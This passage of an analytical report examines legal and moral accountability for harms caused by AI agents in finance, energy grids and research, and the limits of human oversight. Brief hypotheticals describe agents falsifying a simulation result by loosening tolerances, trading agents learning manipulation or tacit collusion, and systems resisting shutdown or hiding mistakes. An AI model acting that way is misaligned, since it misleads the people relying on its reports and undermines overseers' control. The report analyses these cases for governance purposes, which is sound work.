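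Formally, the tool only gave advice, so responsibility stays with the person who acted. Whether she deserves blame depends on what she could have checked. If her screen showed 300 MW on each line and a limit of 500 MW, she could have found the mistake by adding two numbers. If it showed only "safe to disconnect", and checking took a ten-minute calculation when her employer allowed two minutes per request, she had the authority to refuse but lacked the facts and time to use it well.

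In the second version, the managers who set the two-minute limit carry more of the blame. Reed and colleagues say that regulated firms must counter rubber-stamping through training and the way they organise work. Knowledge may also have been split between the supplier, which knew that the tool updated its readings only every few hours, and the utility, which knew how quickly afternoon demand could rise.

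If it goes badly enough, the case includes all four of the gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe. The operator can tell her colleagues only that the tool indicated it was safe. The utility can tell the public little more if the supplier keeps its methods secret. The supplier and the managers may never have thought it was their job to prevent this kind of error. Someone is usually still to blame, but it is hard to look beyond the operator. A useful test is whether another competent operator, with the same screen and the same two minutes, would have made the same decision.

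### A false finding that an AI system writes up

Suppose a research group asks an agent to simulate whether a metal part can survive at 900°C. The simulation keeps failing, so the agent loosens the numerical tolerance until the simulation finishes. It predicts that the part will survive. The agent writes a paper, the head of the group signs it, and another laboratory spends a year trying to build on a false result.

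The agent may even have predicted that the looser tolerance would hide a problem. DeBardeleben notes that a system can foresee this and still choose the change if the reward for completing its task is strong enough. Better prediction doesn't make the agent accountable, since it still has nothing at stake.

Scientific publishing assigns responsibility in advance. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors said chatbots can't be authors because they can't be responsible for the accuracy of a paper. A human author accepts that responsibility by signing. The head of the group may not be to blame for the tolerance, which she knew nothing about, but she is to blame for vouching for work she hadn't checked. This resembles the proposal by Lang and colleagues, except that scientists can't publish in journals that follow the committee's rules without accepting the responsibility.

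To explain the error, the group needs a record of every change the agent made. King calls for complete provenance, a record of where each result came from, partly because AI scientists could automate error. Asking the agent for its reasons is a poor substitute because, as Reed and colleagues warn, a language model's explanation of its own decision can be plausible but false.

The practice fails if no human signs. For example, an agent might post false findings online after its owner has died or disappeared. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) discusses agents that earn enough to pay for their own servers and could outlive their owners, and compares them to ships. A court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, even if its owner is abroad or unknown. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's money or stop its software.

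This proposal doesn't depend on an AI system caring about its future, just as arresting a ship doesn't depend on the ship fearing arrest. DeBardeleben warns that a system with an interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its mistakes, and the proposal avoids that danger. But seizing an agent's money helps only if the agent has money that a court can reach. For now, false findings are more likely to come from a group misusing an agent than from an agent without an owner.

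### An impossibility theorem and its assumptions

A recent mathematical claim goes further than Matthias. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, say they have proved that above a certain level of AI autonomy, no system of individual accountability can meet four reasonable conditions:

- Only those who affected an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share of responsibility exceeds their ability to predict the outcome.
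- At least one participant has a significant share.
- The shares add up to 100%.

The proof concerns a feedback loop of people and AI agents, such as a trader who responds to two agents that respond to her. Tibebu and Shemtaga score each agent's autonomy from 0 to 1 by multiplying two numbers. One measures how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other how far its beliefs are independent of hers. If Λ is the lowest score among the agents in the loop, they argue that no participant can predict certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. With n participants, the second condition therefore gives

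total responsibility ≤ n(1 − Λ)

The participants' shares of responsibility must add up to 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n. For a loop of three participants, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each can bear at most 30%, which leaves 10% of the responsibility unassigned.

The arithmetic is correct, so the claim depends on the assumptions. The second condition is the least plausible. If a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins it and fires at someone, his chance of killing her is one in six, so the condition limits his responsibility for her death to about 17%. Most people would hold him fully responsible because he knowingly took the risk. If he is the only person who affected the outcome, the four conditions conflict even without any AI or feedback loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this problem below their threshold only by assuming that the participants'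 chances of predicting the outcome add up to at least 1.

The proof also considers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop affects, which excludes the manager who decided to deploy the agents and the developer who trained them. Because the model does not include the decision to deploy, the proof does not address the objection that deployment is itself the blameworthy act.

The last condition is doubtful too. People accept that some accidents are nobody's fault, and courts sometimes hold each of several defendants liable for the whole loss. Tibebu and Shemtaga recognise that groups might bear responsibility together, and that the impossibility disappears if the group as a whole only needs to have caused the outcome. If only half the responsibility has to go to someone, the threshold for a loop of three rises from 0.67 to 0.83.

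In another respect the theorem is too permissive, because it allows AI agents to bear some of the responsibility. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's trading example, Λ is 0.621, just below the threshold, so they count accountability as possible. But if the loop contains one trader and two agents, the trader can bear at most 38% of the responsibility, which leaves at least 62% to software that can't compensate an investor or lose a job.

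The scores in their examples are illustrative, not measured from real systems. A hospital system scores 0.175, and the trading system crosses the threshold only after they increase its autonomy. They also tested 3,000 randomly generated systems, but acknowledge that this checks the model's consistency, not whether it describes real deployments.

They conclude that more transparency can't solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy. However, transparency lowers autonomy as they measure it, because a supervisor who can see what an agent believes can better predict what it will do. Making an agent easier to understand could therefore bring it back below the threshold. They also suggest preventing agents from adapting to their human reviewers within a single round of decisions, which would make the agents easier to predict whether or not the theorem applies.

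## Whom the law holds responsible

The law can hold someone responsible for a harm without first deciding who deserves blame. In finance, energy and research, responsibility usually falls on the organisation that carries out the regulated activity, regardless of which tools it uses or who built them.

The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to Reed and colleagues, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for the result. Regulators in France, Britain, Italy and Greece took a similar view of Clearview AI, a company whose software had collected more than three billion images of faces.

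A victim can still have no legal remedy under this approach if the person in charge acted reasonably, the offence requires an intention that nobody had, or the law doesn't compensate that kind of loss.

### Senior managers and their "reasonable steps"

British financial law holds individuals responsible as well as firms. In 2013 a parliamentary commission concluded that top bankers had avoided responsibility for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, therefore requires a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities.

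The FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017) sets out when the regulator can act against one of these managers. The regulator must prove that the firm broke a regulatory requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity at the time, and that she failed to take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take. It decides how far her responsibility extended by using her statement of responsibilities and the firm's map of who manages what.

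Suppose a lender's new credit model wrongly rejects thousands of applicants. The manager in charge of lending has a good defence if she had staff test the model on past applications, arranged a warning for unusual refusal rates and acted on it. She has almost no defence if she only read the supplier's brochure before approving the model. The firm may still owe its customers redress even if the manager has a good defence.

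A useful precedent involves ordinary software at TSB, a British bank. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. The Bank of England announced that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, had also fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the outsourcing. SABIS, an IT company in the same banking group, had run the project, but Abarca was responsible for TSB's relationship with it, according to the PRA's final notice. He should have obtained better evidence that SABIS was ready.

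The same reasoning would apply to a manager who buys an AI agent. Her task could be harder than Abarca's, because a bank can rehearse a migration, but an agent will face situations that nobody rehearsed.

### The FCA's statement on AI agents

On 24 November 2026 the FCA confirmed that the regime covers AI agents. Firms must show that they understand the systems they use, including how much autonomy those systems have and how to control them under stress, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The requirement applies whether a firm builds an agent or buys one. The FCA can fine firms, ban individuals from regulated work and prosecute.

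Firms must also prepare for customers who use their own AI agents. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, a bank should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do and whether to accept its payment instructions. The FCA also referred to its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm.

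The FCA also addressed the statement to technology companies. CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* notes that it came out on the day Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain. Meta says Muse can renew car insurance and chase refunds. The FCA named no companies, but it warned that a business can't avoid financial regulation by calling itself a technology provider. A business may need authorisation if its agent gives financial advice or provides payment services.

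What counts as a reasonable step is still vague. An FCA director, David Geale, has said that individuals are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need, according to *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), an article by the software vendor Aveni. In October the FCA published 20 short case studies, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) describes as illustrative. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms had deployed AI before deciding who could challenge it, so staff had no clear route for raising problems. Such examples make carelessness easier to recognise, but they are less help to a careful manager who wants to know when she has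 tested an agent enough.

### A responsible party who may be missing

The FCA's Mills Review examined how well the regime would work as people hand over more decisions to AI. It found that responsibility stays clear while AI is a tool, a collaborator or a source of recommendations. Oversight becomes harder when a person only approves the AI's actions. When a person only observes an agent acting within agreed limits, the firm may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. The Review warns that regulators might then be unable to identify who was in fact responsible.

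The regime names a manager in advance, but the regulator still has to prove that she failed to take a reasonable step. If an agent causes harm that no reasonable test or limit would have prevented, the firm may have to pay while no individual faces a penalty. Philosophers also find it hardest to identify anyone to blame when an accident follows a reasonable decision.

The Review nevertheless supports keeping the regime, and no firm that responded to it argued for changing the basic model. A company can treat a fine as a cost of growing quickly, but a manager who could lose her career has a stronger reason to slow down. The Review predicts that better testing tools will help her show that she took reasonable steps.

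The Review raises more concern about companies outside the FCA's regime. Companies need FCA authorisation only for activities on a list that the government controls, and a chatbot that gives general information may not be carrying out any of them. About 26% of people in the Review's consumer research trusted general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, though few understood that the usual routes to compensation wouldn't apply. According to Legal 500, Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told MPs in October 2026 that the regime's boundary may eventually have to move, but that this was a question for society and Parliament.

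### Market manipulation without a manipulator

Some offences depend on what a person intended, so they are hard to apply when a program discovers the behaviour by itself. American law, for example, treats a cancelled order as spoofing only if the trader already intended to cancel it when placing it. In the first criminal trial for spoofing, in 2015, prosecutors proved the intent of the trader Michael Coscia partly through his programmer, who testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy".

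Suppose a firm instead tells a learning agent to maximise profit, and the agent learns that placing large orders and then cancelling them moves the price. Nobody asked it to manipulate the market, and the managers may not know what it is doing. Prosecutors could still argue that the firm intended the result if managers noticed the pattern and left the agent running. American regulators can also bring some manipulation cases for recklessness, which covers a firm that ignored obvious warnings.

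Civil rules in Britain and the EU mostly avoid this difficulty because the regulator doesn't have to prove intent. They prohibit trading that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The firm that deployed the agent would be responsible for the agent's orders. Criminal charges still generally require a guilty state of mind.

An effects test can miss an agent that sells heavily because it predicts a panic, since its orders are genuine and may send no false signal. Competition law is also hard to apply to two agents that each learn to limit their orders, because it generally requires an agreement or some other form of coordination between firms. In the DRCF's *The future of agentic AI*, four British regulators, including the FCA and the competition authority, note that agents may learn to coordinate whether or not their developer or deployer intended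 it.

### Grid operators and energy traders

American reliability standards bind companies that register as users, owners or operators of the main power network. Each requirement specifies which kind of company must meet it, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. One standard requires a transmission operator to ensure that someone assesses the state of its grid at least every 30 minutes. An outside company may supply the assessment, but the registered operator is responsible if no one does it.

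The same is true of software. If a control-room tool recommends disconnecting the wrong line and an employee disconnects it, the standards hold the registered company responsible, not the employee or the tool's developer. Utilities must also have a plan for cybersecurity risks when they buy software for critical systems, but the standard requiring this plan expressly leaves out whether the supplier fulfills its contract.

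Energy law is quite good at identifying who must keep the grid reliable, but it does much less to compensate people when the grid fails. A penalty against the operator doesn't compensate a town that lost power. Many American utilities have terms of service, approved by state regulators, that protect them from claims over outages unless they were grossly negligent. After the Texas blackouts of February 2021, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that ERCOT, the grid operator, had sovereign immunity, which normally protects governments from lawsuits.

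Energy traders in the EU have duties under REMIT, the regulation against insider trading and manipulation in wholesale energy markets. Since a 2024 revision, REMIT has explicitly covered algorithmic trading, which it defines as trading where a computer algorithm decides, with little or no human intervention, whether to place an order, when, at what price or for how much. The definition does not depend on whether the algorithm counts as AI, so software that sets a battery's offers would usually qualify whether it uses a neural network or three fixed rules.

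A company that trades this way must notify its national regulator and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. It must keep its systems under control, and the regulator can demand a description of its strategy. If the battery's owner hires another company to trade, the company that places the orders has these duties. They do not apply to a supplier that only sells the software. Like the rules for financial markets, REMIT covers misleading signals as well as deliberate schemes. Fines for manipulation can reach 15% of a company's annual turnover.

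### Authors, universities and laboratories

Researchers answer mainly to their employers, funders and journals. A journal can retract a false paper whether or not anyone is at fault, but a finding of misconduct requires fault. US federal agencies define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and they exclude honest error. Falsification includes manipulating a process so that the record no longer represents the research accurately.

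An agent that loosens a simulation's numerical tolerance to get a finished result may produce what looks like falsification, but investigators have to examine what the human authors knew. The US rules for health research define recklessness as indifference to a known risk. If the head of the group had seen the agent do this before and signed the paper anyway, she could be guilty of misconduct. If she had never heard of such behaviour and didn't check, she might be careless but not reckless.

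In the United States, the university normally investigates suspected research misconduct first. For research funded by the public health agencies, the federal Office of Research Integrity reviews the university's findings, and the government can bar an offender from receiving federal money. Britain has no statutory regulator for research misconduct, so universities investigate their own staff and funders can withdraw support. Neither system normally compensates a laboratory that spent a year building on another laboratory's false result.

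Biosafety rules are stricter because an experiment can hurt people outside the laboratory. Institutions that receive money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for genetic engineering must have a biosafety committee, and the lead scientist is responsible for following the rules. If a language model designs the experiment, these duties don't pass to its developer. British law on genetically modified organisms, enforced by the Health and Safety Executive, requires a risk assessment before work begins and also applies to private companies.

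American coverage is less complete. Anyone who holds certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the federal government, but for a private company that works with other organisms and takes no NIH money, following the NIH's rules may be voluntary. The operator of an automated laboratory that accepts designs from distant customers or their agents needs to know which of these rules apply before the robots start work.

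### What the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act applies across sectors and puts duties on both developers and deployers. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and it treats finance, energy and research very differently from one another.

| Use | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | High-risk |
| Pricing or assessing risk for life and health insurance | High-risk |
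| Safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating | High-risk |
| Detecting financial fraud | Excluded from the credit category |
| Trading and portfolio management | Not listed |
| Lending to companies | Not listed |
| Systems developed and used solely for scientific research | Exempt from the Act |

The electricity category covers only safety components, which the Act's introductory text describes as systems that protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water pressure monitors. A program that sets a battery's prices is unlikely to qualify. A demand forecast is harder to classify because it is ordinarily used for planning, but an error in it could contribute to a blackout.

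The research exemption covers only systems developed specifically for research, such as the A-Lab's recipe software. GPT-5 is a general-purpose model, so using it to design protein experiments wouldn't release OpenAI from the duties the Act places on developers of such models.

A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep logs and suspend it if it appears to create a serious risk. Reed and colleagues object that compliance can become a formality. A regulator can easily check whether a firm completed its documents, but the documents prevent harm only if lawmakers predicted the right risks. They also note that developers of general-purpose models only have to supply generic information, so a bank using such a model may learn little about the risks of its own use.

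The Act lets a person harmed by a high-risk credit system ask the lender to explain the system's role in the decision, but it excludes critical infrastructure from this right. A household that loses power because of an AI safety component would have to rely on other law for an explanation.

These duties aren't in force yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

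Data protection law already gives borrowers some protection. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplied scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. EU law restricts such decisions, and a supplier can't always avoid the restrictions by calling its output advice. The ruling also covers scores from simple statistical models that may not count as AI under the Act.

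### Injury, damaged property and lost money

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets a person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The claimant must still show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

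It also requires courts to take account of a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they judge whether the product is defective. If a case is so technically complex that the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume either one once the victim shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.

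However, the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. Only individuals can claim. They can do so for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and for lost or corrupted personal data. A person whose home battery catches fire because its charging software was defective can claim for the damage to her house. An investor who loses €50,000 because a trading agent was defective can't claim, and neither can a borrower who is refused a loan or a factory that loses a day's production in a blackout.

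Electricity has long counted as a product. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a local network operator liable for damage that a voltage surge caused to household appliances. A power cut is different, because the customer receives no electricity rather than defective electricity. A family might try to claim against the developer of a faulty control-room program for food spoiled in a power cut, but it would have to persuade a court that the defect caused the loss.

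The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill part of this gap. The directive would have made evidence easier to obtain and causation easier to prove in fault-based claims, including claims for financial loss where national law allows them. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Investors must therefore rely on their contracts, financial regulation and national negligence law, under which courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial loss.

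### Is existing law enough?

One argument for leaving the law alone is that most of it doesn't mention technology, so a bank must treat customers properly whether it uses a clerk, a spreadsheet or an agent. The four British regulators agree that existing rules apply to agents, according to Financial Institutions News. Rathi has also argued that AI changes "every three to six months", reports Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Financial Services* (2025), so detailed rules could be out of date before firms finish applying them. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade association, accepts that some points are uncertain but wants regulators to address them individually, with the industry's help.

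Some evidence supports the argument that existing law is enough, though firms naturally prefer fewer new duties. The Dutch tax authority's defence failed under a law that was not written for AI, and regulators fined Abarca over a supplier's work without a special rule about software. British MPs on the Treasury Committee are less satisfied. In January 2026 they criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury (Ropes & Gray, 2026). They wanted clearer guidance and tests of how AI would behave in a crisis.

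Reed and colleagues think the existing tools are still suitable but that regulating only the firm that uses AI won't be enough. They argue, in part, that rules about outcomes are weaker in practice than in theory. A firm that causes a bad outcome has technically broken the rule, whatever the reason, but regulators publish guidance on good systems and go easier on firms that follow it, so the duty becomes closer to one of diligence. Close monitoring can also count against a firm because its records prove it knew about a problem, while a firm that did little monitoring can plead ignorance.

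They would therefore extend regulation to developers and other suppliers, who may know about weaknesses that the deployer can't discover. Contracts are one way to do this. The FCA already requires firms that outsource important work to secure the supplier's cooperation and access to its data, and cloud companies responded by offering special terms to financial firms. AI developers may resist similar terms because the risk of an agent acting unexpectedly is hard to price.

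The other way is to regulate a company directly, which the British government can do by designating it a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. The company must then assess itself every year, test how it would cope with serious disruption and take part in exercises. These rules would help if a model used by 50 banks stopped working, but they were not designed for a model that keeps running and gives one bank's customers bad advice.

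Reed and colleagues acknowledge that direct regulation has drawbacks. Many large developers are American, and their government may object to British rules. A developer with customers in 40 countries could face 40 sets of duties, some contradictory. Regulators may also lack the expertise to use the information they collect. Microsoft, which supplies AI to financial firms, funded the research. The proposal would add to Microsoft's duties, though a large company could meet them more easily than a small rival.

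The strongest practical evidence for reform comes from the firms already held responsible. After an exercise with about 140 of them, the FCA reported that they found it a "challenge" to judge whether suppliers' use of AI fitted their own risk policies, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). A rule that punishes managers for failing to get assurance about a supplier's AI works only if they can get it. This supports requiring developers to disclose known weaknesses, but it is weaker support for making them share liability for every deployment, since developers often don't know how a customer will use the model.

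For payments, a specific change may be better than a general AI law. British banks must usually refund payments that a customer didn't authorise. If a customer has given an AI agent standing permission to move her savings and the agent misreads an interest rate, her bank can argue that she authorised the transfer, which would leave her with the loss. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that current identity checks are designed for payments that a human starts, and it expects new rules on consent and on who bears such losses.

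The table sets out where responsibility would probably fall for the main harms.

| Harm | Who answers | Rule | What is left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credit model wrongly refuses loans | Lender and, in Britain, possibly a senior manager | Consumer Duty and Senior Managers regime; in the EU, data protection law and later the AI Act | Managers who took reasonable steps |
| A trading agent misleads the market | Trading firm | Market-abuse law | Lawful trades that deepen a panic; US spoofing that no person intended |
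| Two trading agents learn not to compete | Possibly nobody | Competition law | Coordination without an agreement |
| A customer's agent makes a bad but authorised payment | Usually the customer | British payment law | The customer's loss |
| A wrong AI recommendation causes a US blackout | Registered grid operator | Reliability standards | Most losses of homes and businesses |
| Battery software manipulates EU power prices | Company that places the orders | REMIT | A software supplier that doesn't trade |
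| An agent falsifies a scientific result | Authors who signed the paper | Journal policies and misconduct rules | Carelessness short of recklessness; other laboratories' wasted work |
| An AI-designed experiment releases a dangerous organism | Laboratory and, under NIH rules, its lead scientist | Biosafety law and funding conditions | Some privately funded US work; the model's developer |
| Defective AI injures someone in the EU | Manufacturer | Product Liability Directive | Purely financial loss; losses of companies |

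## What human oversight can and cannot do

A firm responsible for an AI system often appoints someone to oversee it, and the EU's AI Act will require this for high-risk systems. That person can prevent harm if she recognises a bad action and still has time to stop it. Both become less likely as a system takes more actions and makes fewer mistakes, so firms have to choose carefully what people review.

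### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked what it takes for people to control a machine that acts by itself. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons, gives two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
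- Tracing: its actions lead back to at least one person, among those who designed or use it, who understands what it can do and knows that others may hold her responsible for it.

Neither condition requires a person to be watching. A power plant's governor meets both unattended because it raises output when the grid's frequency falls, as the engineers who installed it intended, and they understand the formula it follows. The operator whose screen showed only "safe to disconnect" was present for every decision, but her click gave her little control over the outcome.

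One way to check tracking is to change a reason and see whether the system's behaviour changes. Suppose the customer tells the agent that moves her savings that she has to pay a builder £9,000 on Friday. If the agent still locks her money away for a month to earn a better rate, it fails the test, even though it is following her original instruction. An agent built on a language model may do better here than older software, because the customer can explain her reasons in ordinary words. Tracing is harder, since even the agent's developer may not fully understand why it acts as it does.

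The conditions for meaningful control don't specify whose reasons a system should track. The least-cost rule for sharing out a power shortage tracks the grid operator's reasons perfectly, but Southside's residents would object that those are the wrong reasons. A system can therefore be under meaningful control and still pursue an unfair objective.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, published its final guidance on AI on 15 October 2026. It wants overseers to have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, according to ABC Color's *El Consejo de Estabilidad Financiera insta a los bancos* (2026). Incentive is easy to overlook. A payments clerk may have the skill and authority to refuse a transfer, but if her manager judges her by how many she clears in an hour, she has a reason not to look closely.

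### The arithmetic of approving everything

Suppose a bank's agents take 10,000 actions a day, such as refunds and transfers, and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 333 hours a day, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts. If the agents also run at weekends, the bank would need nearly 60 people working five-day weeks.

Now suppose that five of the 10,000 actions are harmful. The number that reviewers catch each day is

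H × r × d

Here H is the number of harmful actions, r is the proportion of them that reach a reviewer, and d is the proportion of those that the reviewer recognises as harmful. If people review everything, r is 1. If they check a random 1%, r is 0.01, and even perfect reviewers catch only 0.05 harmful actions a day, or one every 20 days, while the agents take about 100 in that time. There is a 37% chance that the reviewers will find none in 20 days.

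The bank can do much better if software scores each action for risk and reviewers check the riskiest 1%. If four of the five harmful actions fall in that group, r is 0.8. The table assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action they see.

| What people review | Actions a day | Time a day | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 333 hours | 5 a day |
| A random 1% | 100 | 3.3 hours | 1 every 20 days |
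| The riskiest 1% | 100 | 3.3 hours | 4 a day |
| The riskiest 1%, plus 100 others at random | 200 | 6.7 hours | About 4 a day |

The random check in the last row takes three hours and is poor at catching rare harms, but it is good at revealing common faults that nobody expected and that the risk score misses. Suppose an update causes the agents to misread temporary interest rates as permanent ones in 2% of their actions, or 200 times a day. Each transfer is small and goes to a well-known bank, so it gets a low score, and the reviewers of the riskiest actions see none of these mistakes. A random check of 100 actions has an 87% chance of including at least one of them on the first day.

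A bank can hold a risky transfer until someone approves it, but a random check usually happens after the transfer, when the money may be gone. If the check finds a fault, the bank can still fix it before the next day's transfers.

Another weakness of a fixed threshold is that people can learn where it is. If every payment above £10,000 needs approval, a fraudster who has tricked an agent can have it send ten payments of £9,900. A limit on the daily total would catch this unless the fraudster used several accounts. Research is easier in this respect because, as King points out, nature may be hard to understand but isn't trying to deceive the scientist.

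### What reviewers miss

Human reviewers miss some harmful actions, and they miss a larger share when harm is rare. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search images of luggage for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in a hundred did.

Each of the bank's 42 reviewers would see harmful actions at a much lower rate than that, about one every eight working days, after approving some 2,000 harmless ones. If the whole team recognised 60% of the harmful actions, it would stop three a day. One person reviewing only the riskiest 1% of actions, where one in 25 is harmful, would see four harmful actions a day and could stop as many as the team by recognising three of them. Reviewing every action could therefore take about a hundred times as much staff time and stop no more harm.

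Reviewers also tend to accept a recommendation because it comes from a machine, which researchers call automation bias. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, who classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The experiment was small, and its "AI" was wrong more often than a useful product would be, but reviewers may be even less likely to question a system they have more reason to trust.

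There is some evidence that people rely too much on AI advice. In a study released in 2022, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI advice of different quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on each application and judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker AI. In a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, he and his colleagues chose a business problem that the language model GPT-4 tended to get wrong. About 84% of consultants working without AI solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it.

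These experiments tested people making decisions with AI advice, which isn't quite the same as approving an agent's action. Approvers may be in a worse position, because the agent has already done the work and they have to find a reason to object. But they may also be more suspicious if their only job is to look for mistakes.

A broader review suggests that adding a person often doesn't improve accuracy. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where the person was better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. An approver is therefore most useful when she has information the system lacks, such as that a customer has just died or that a repair crew is still working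 on the line.

Bad design can make a check almost worthless. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss them all without scrolling down. Other controls blocked part of the order, but the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. British regulators later fined the bank nearly £62 million. AI played no part, but an agent that asks for approval hundreds of times a day could train its approver to approve requests without reading them.

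The Financial Stability Board's consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their reviews and investigating cases where someone always approves what an agent recommends. To find out whether the reviewer is careless or the agent is very good, a firm can plant bad actions among the real ones and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports test security staff this way by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. Planting bad actions also makes them less rare, which should help keep reviewers alert.

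### Losing the skill to take over

When an automated system fails, the person supervising it may have to do its job. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why this is harder than it sounds, drawing mainly on industrial control rooms.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, including dealing with the machine when it goes wrong. These remaining tasks are often the hardest. They require practised skills and a current picture of the process, both of which operators used to get from running it by hand. Now operators mostly watch, and people find it difficult to pay close attention for long to something that hardly ever changes. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

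She also saw a problem with checking the machine's decisions. If a firm uses a computer because it can weigh more information than a person, or weigh it faster, the operator can't repeat its reasoning in time to approve each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

The best recent measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain some of the fall. Three months is also a surprisingly short time in which to lose skill,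 and the doctors may instead have become less attentive once they were used to having help.

Long reliance on automation seems to weaken some of pilots' skills more than others. When Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014, the pilots' ability to fly by hand had mostly survived. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. A grid operator might similarly remember how to open a circuit breaker but be slow to work out which one to open.

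Results from control rooms are more mixed. Many laboratory studies have found that more automation improves routine work but makes failures harder to handle. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported in 2020 that they didn't find this pattern among licensed operators in realistic nuclear plant simulators. Professional training may protect against this problem, although a simulator session can't measure the effect of years without practice.

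According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB's final report lists workforce deskilling among the risks of AI. The obvious remedy is regular practice. American reliability standards already require many grid operators to use simulation in their emergency training. A lender could have its underwriters decide one application in 20 before they see the model's score. This would be slower and sometimes produce a worse decision, but it would show the lender how its staff compare with the model.

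### Three views on approval

Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England told a European Central Bank forum in Portugal that relying on human approval for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic". She said that existing frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents and that better governance and accountability may be needed, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. Her point applies to the bank with 10,000 actions a day, which would lose much of the speed and savings that made agents attractive even if it hired the 42 reviewers.

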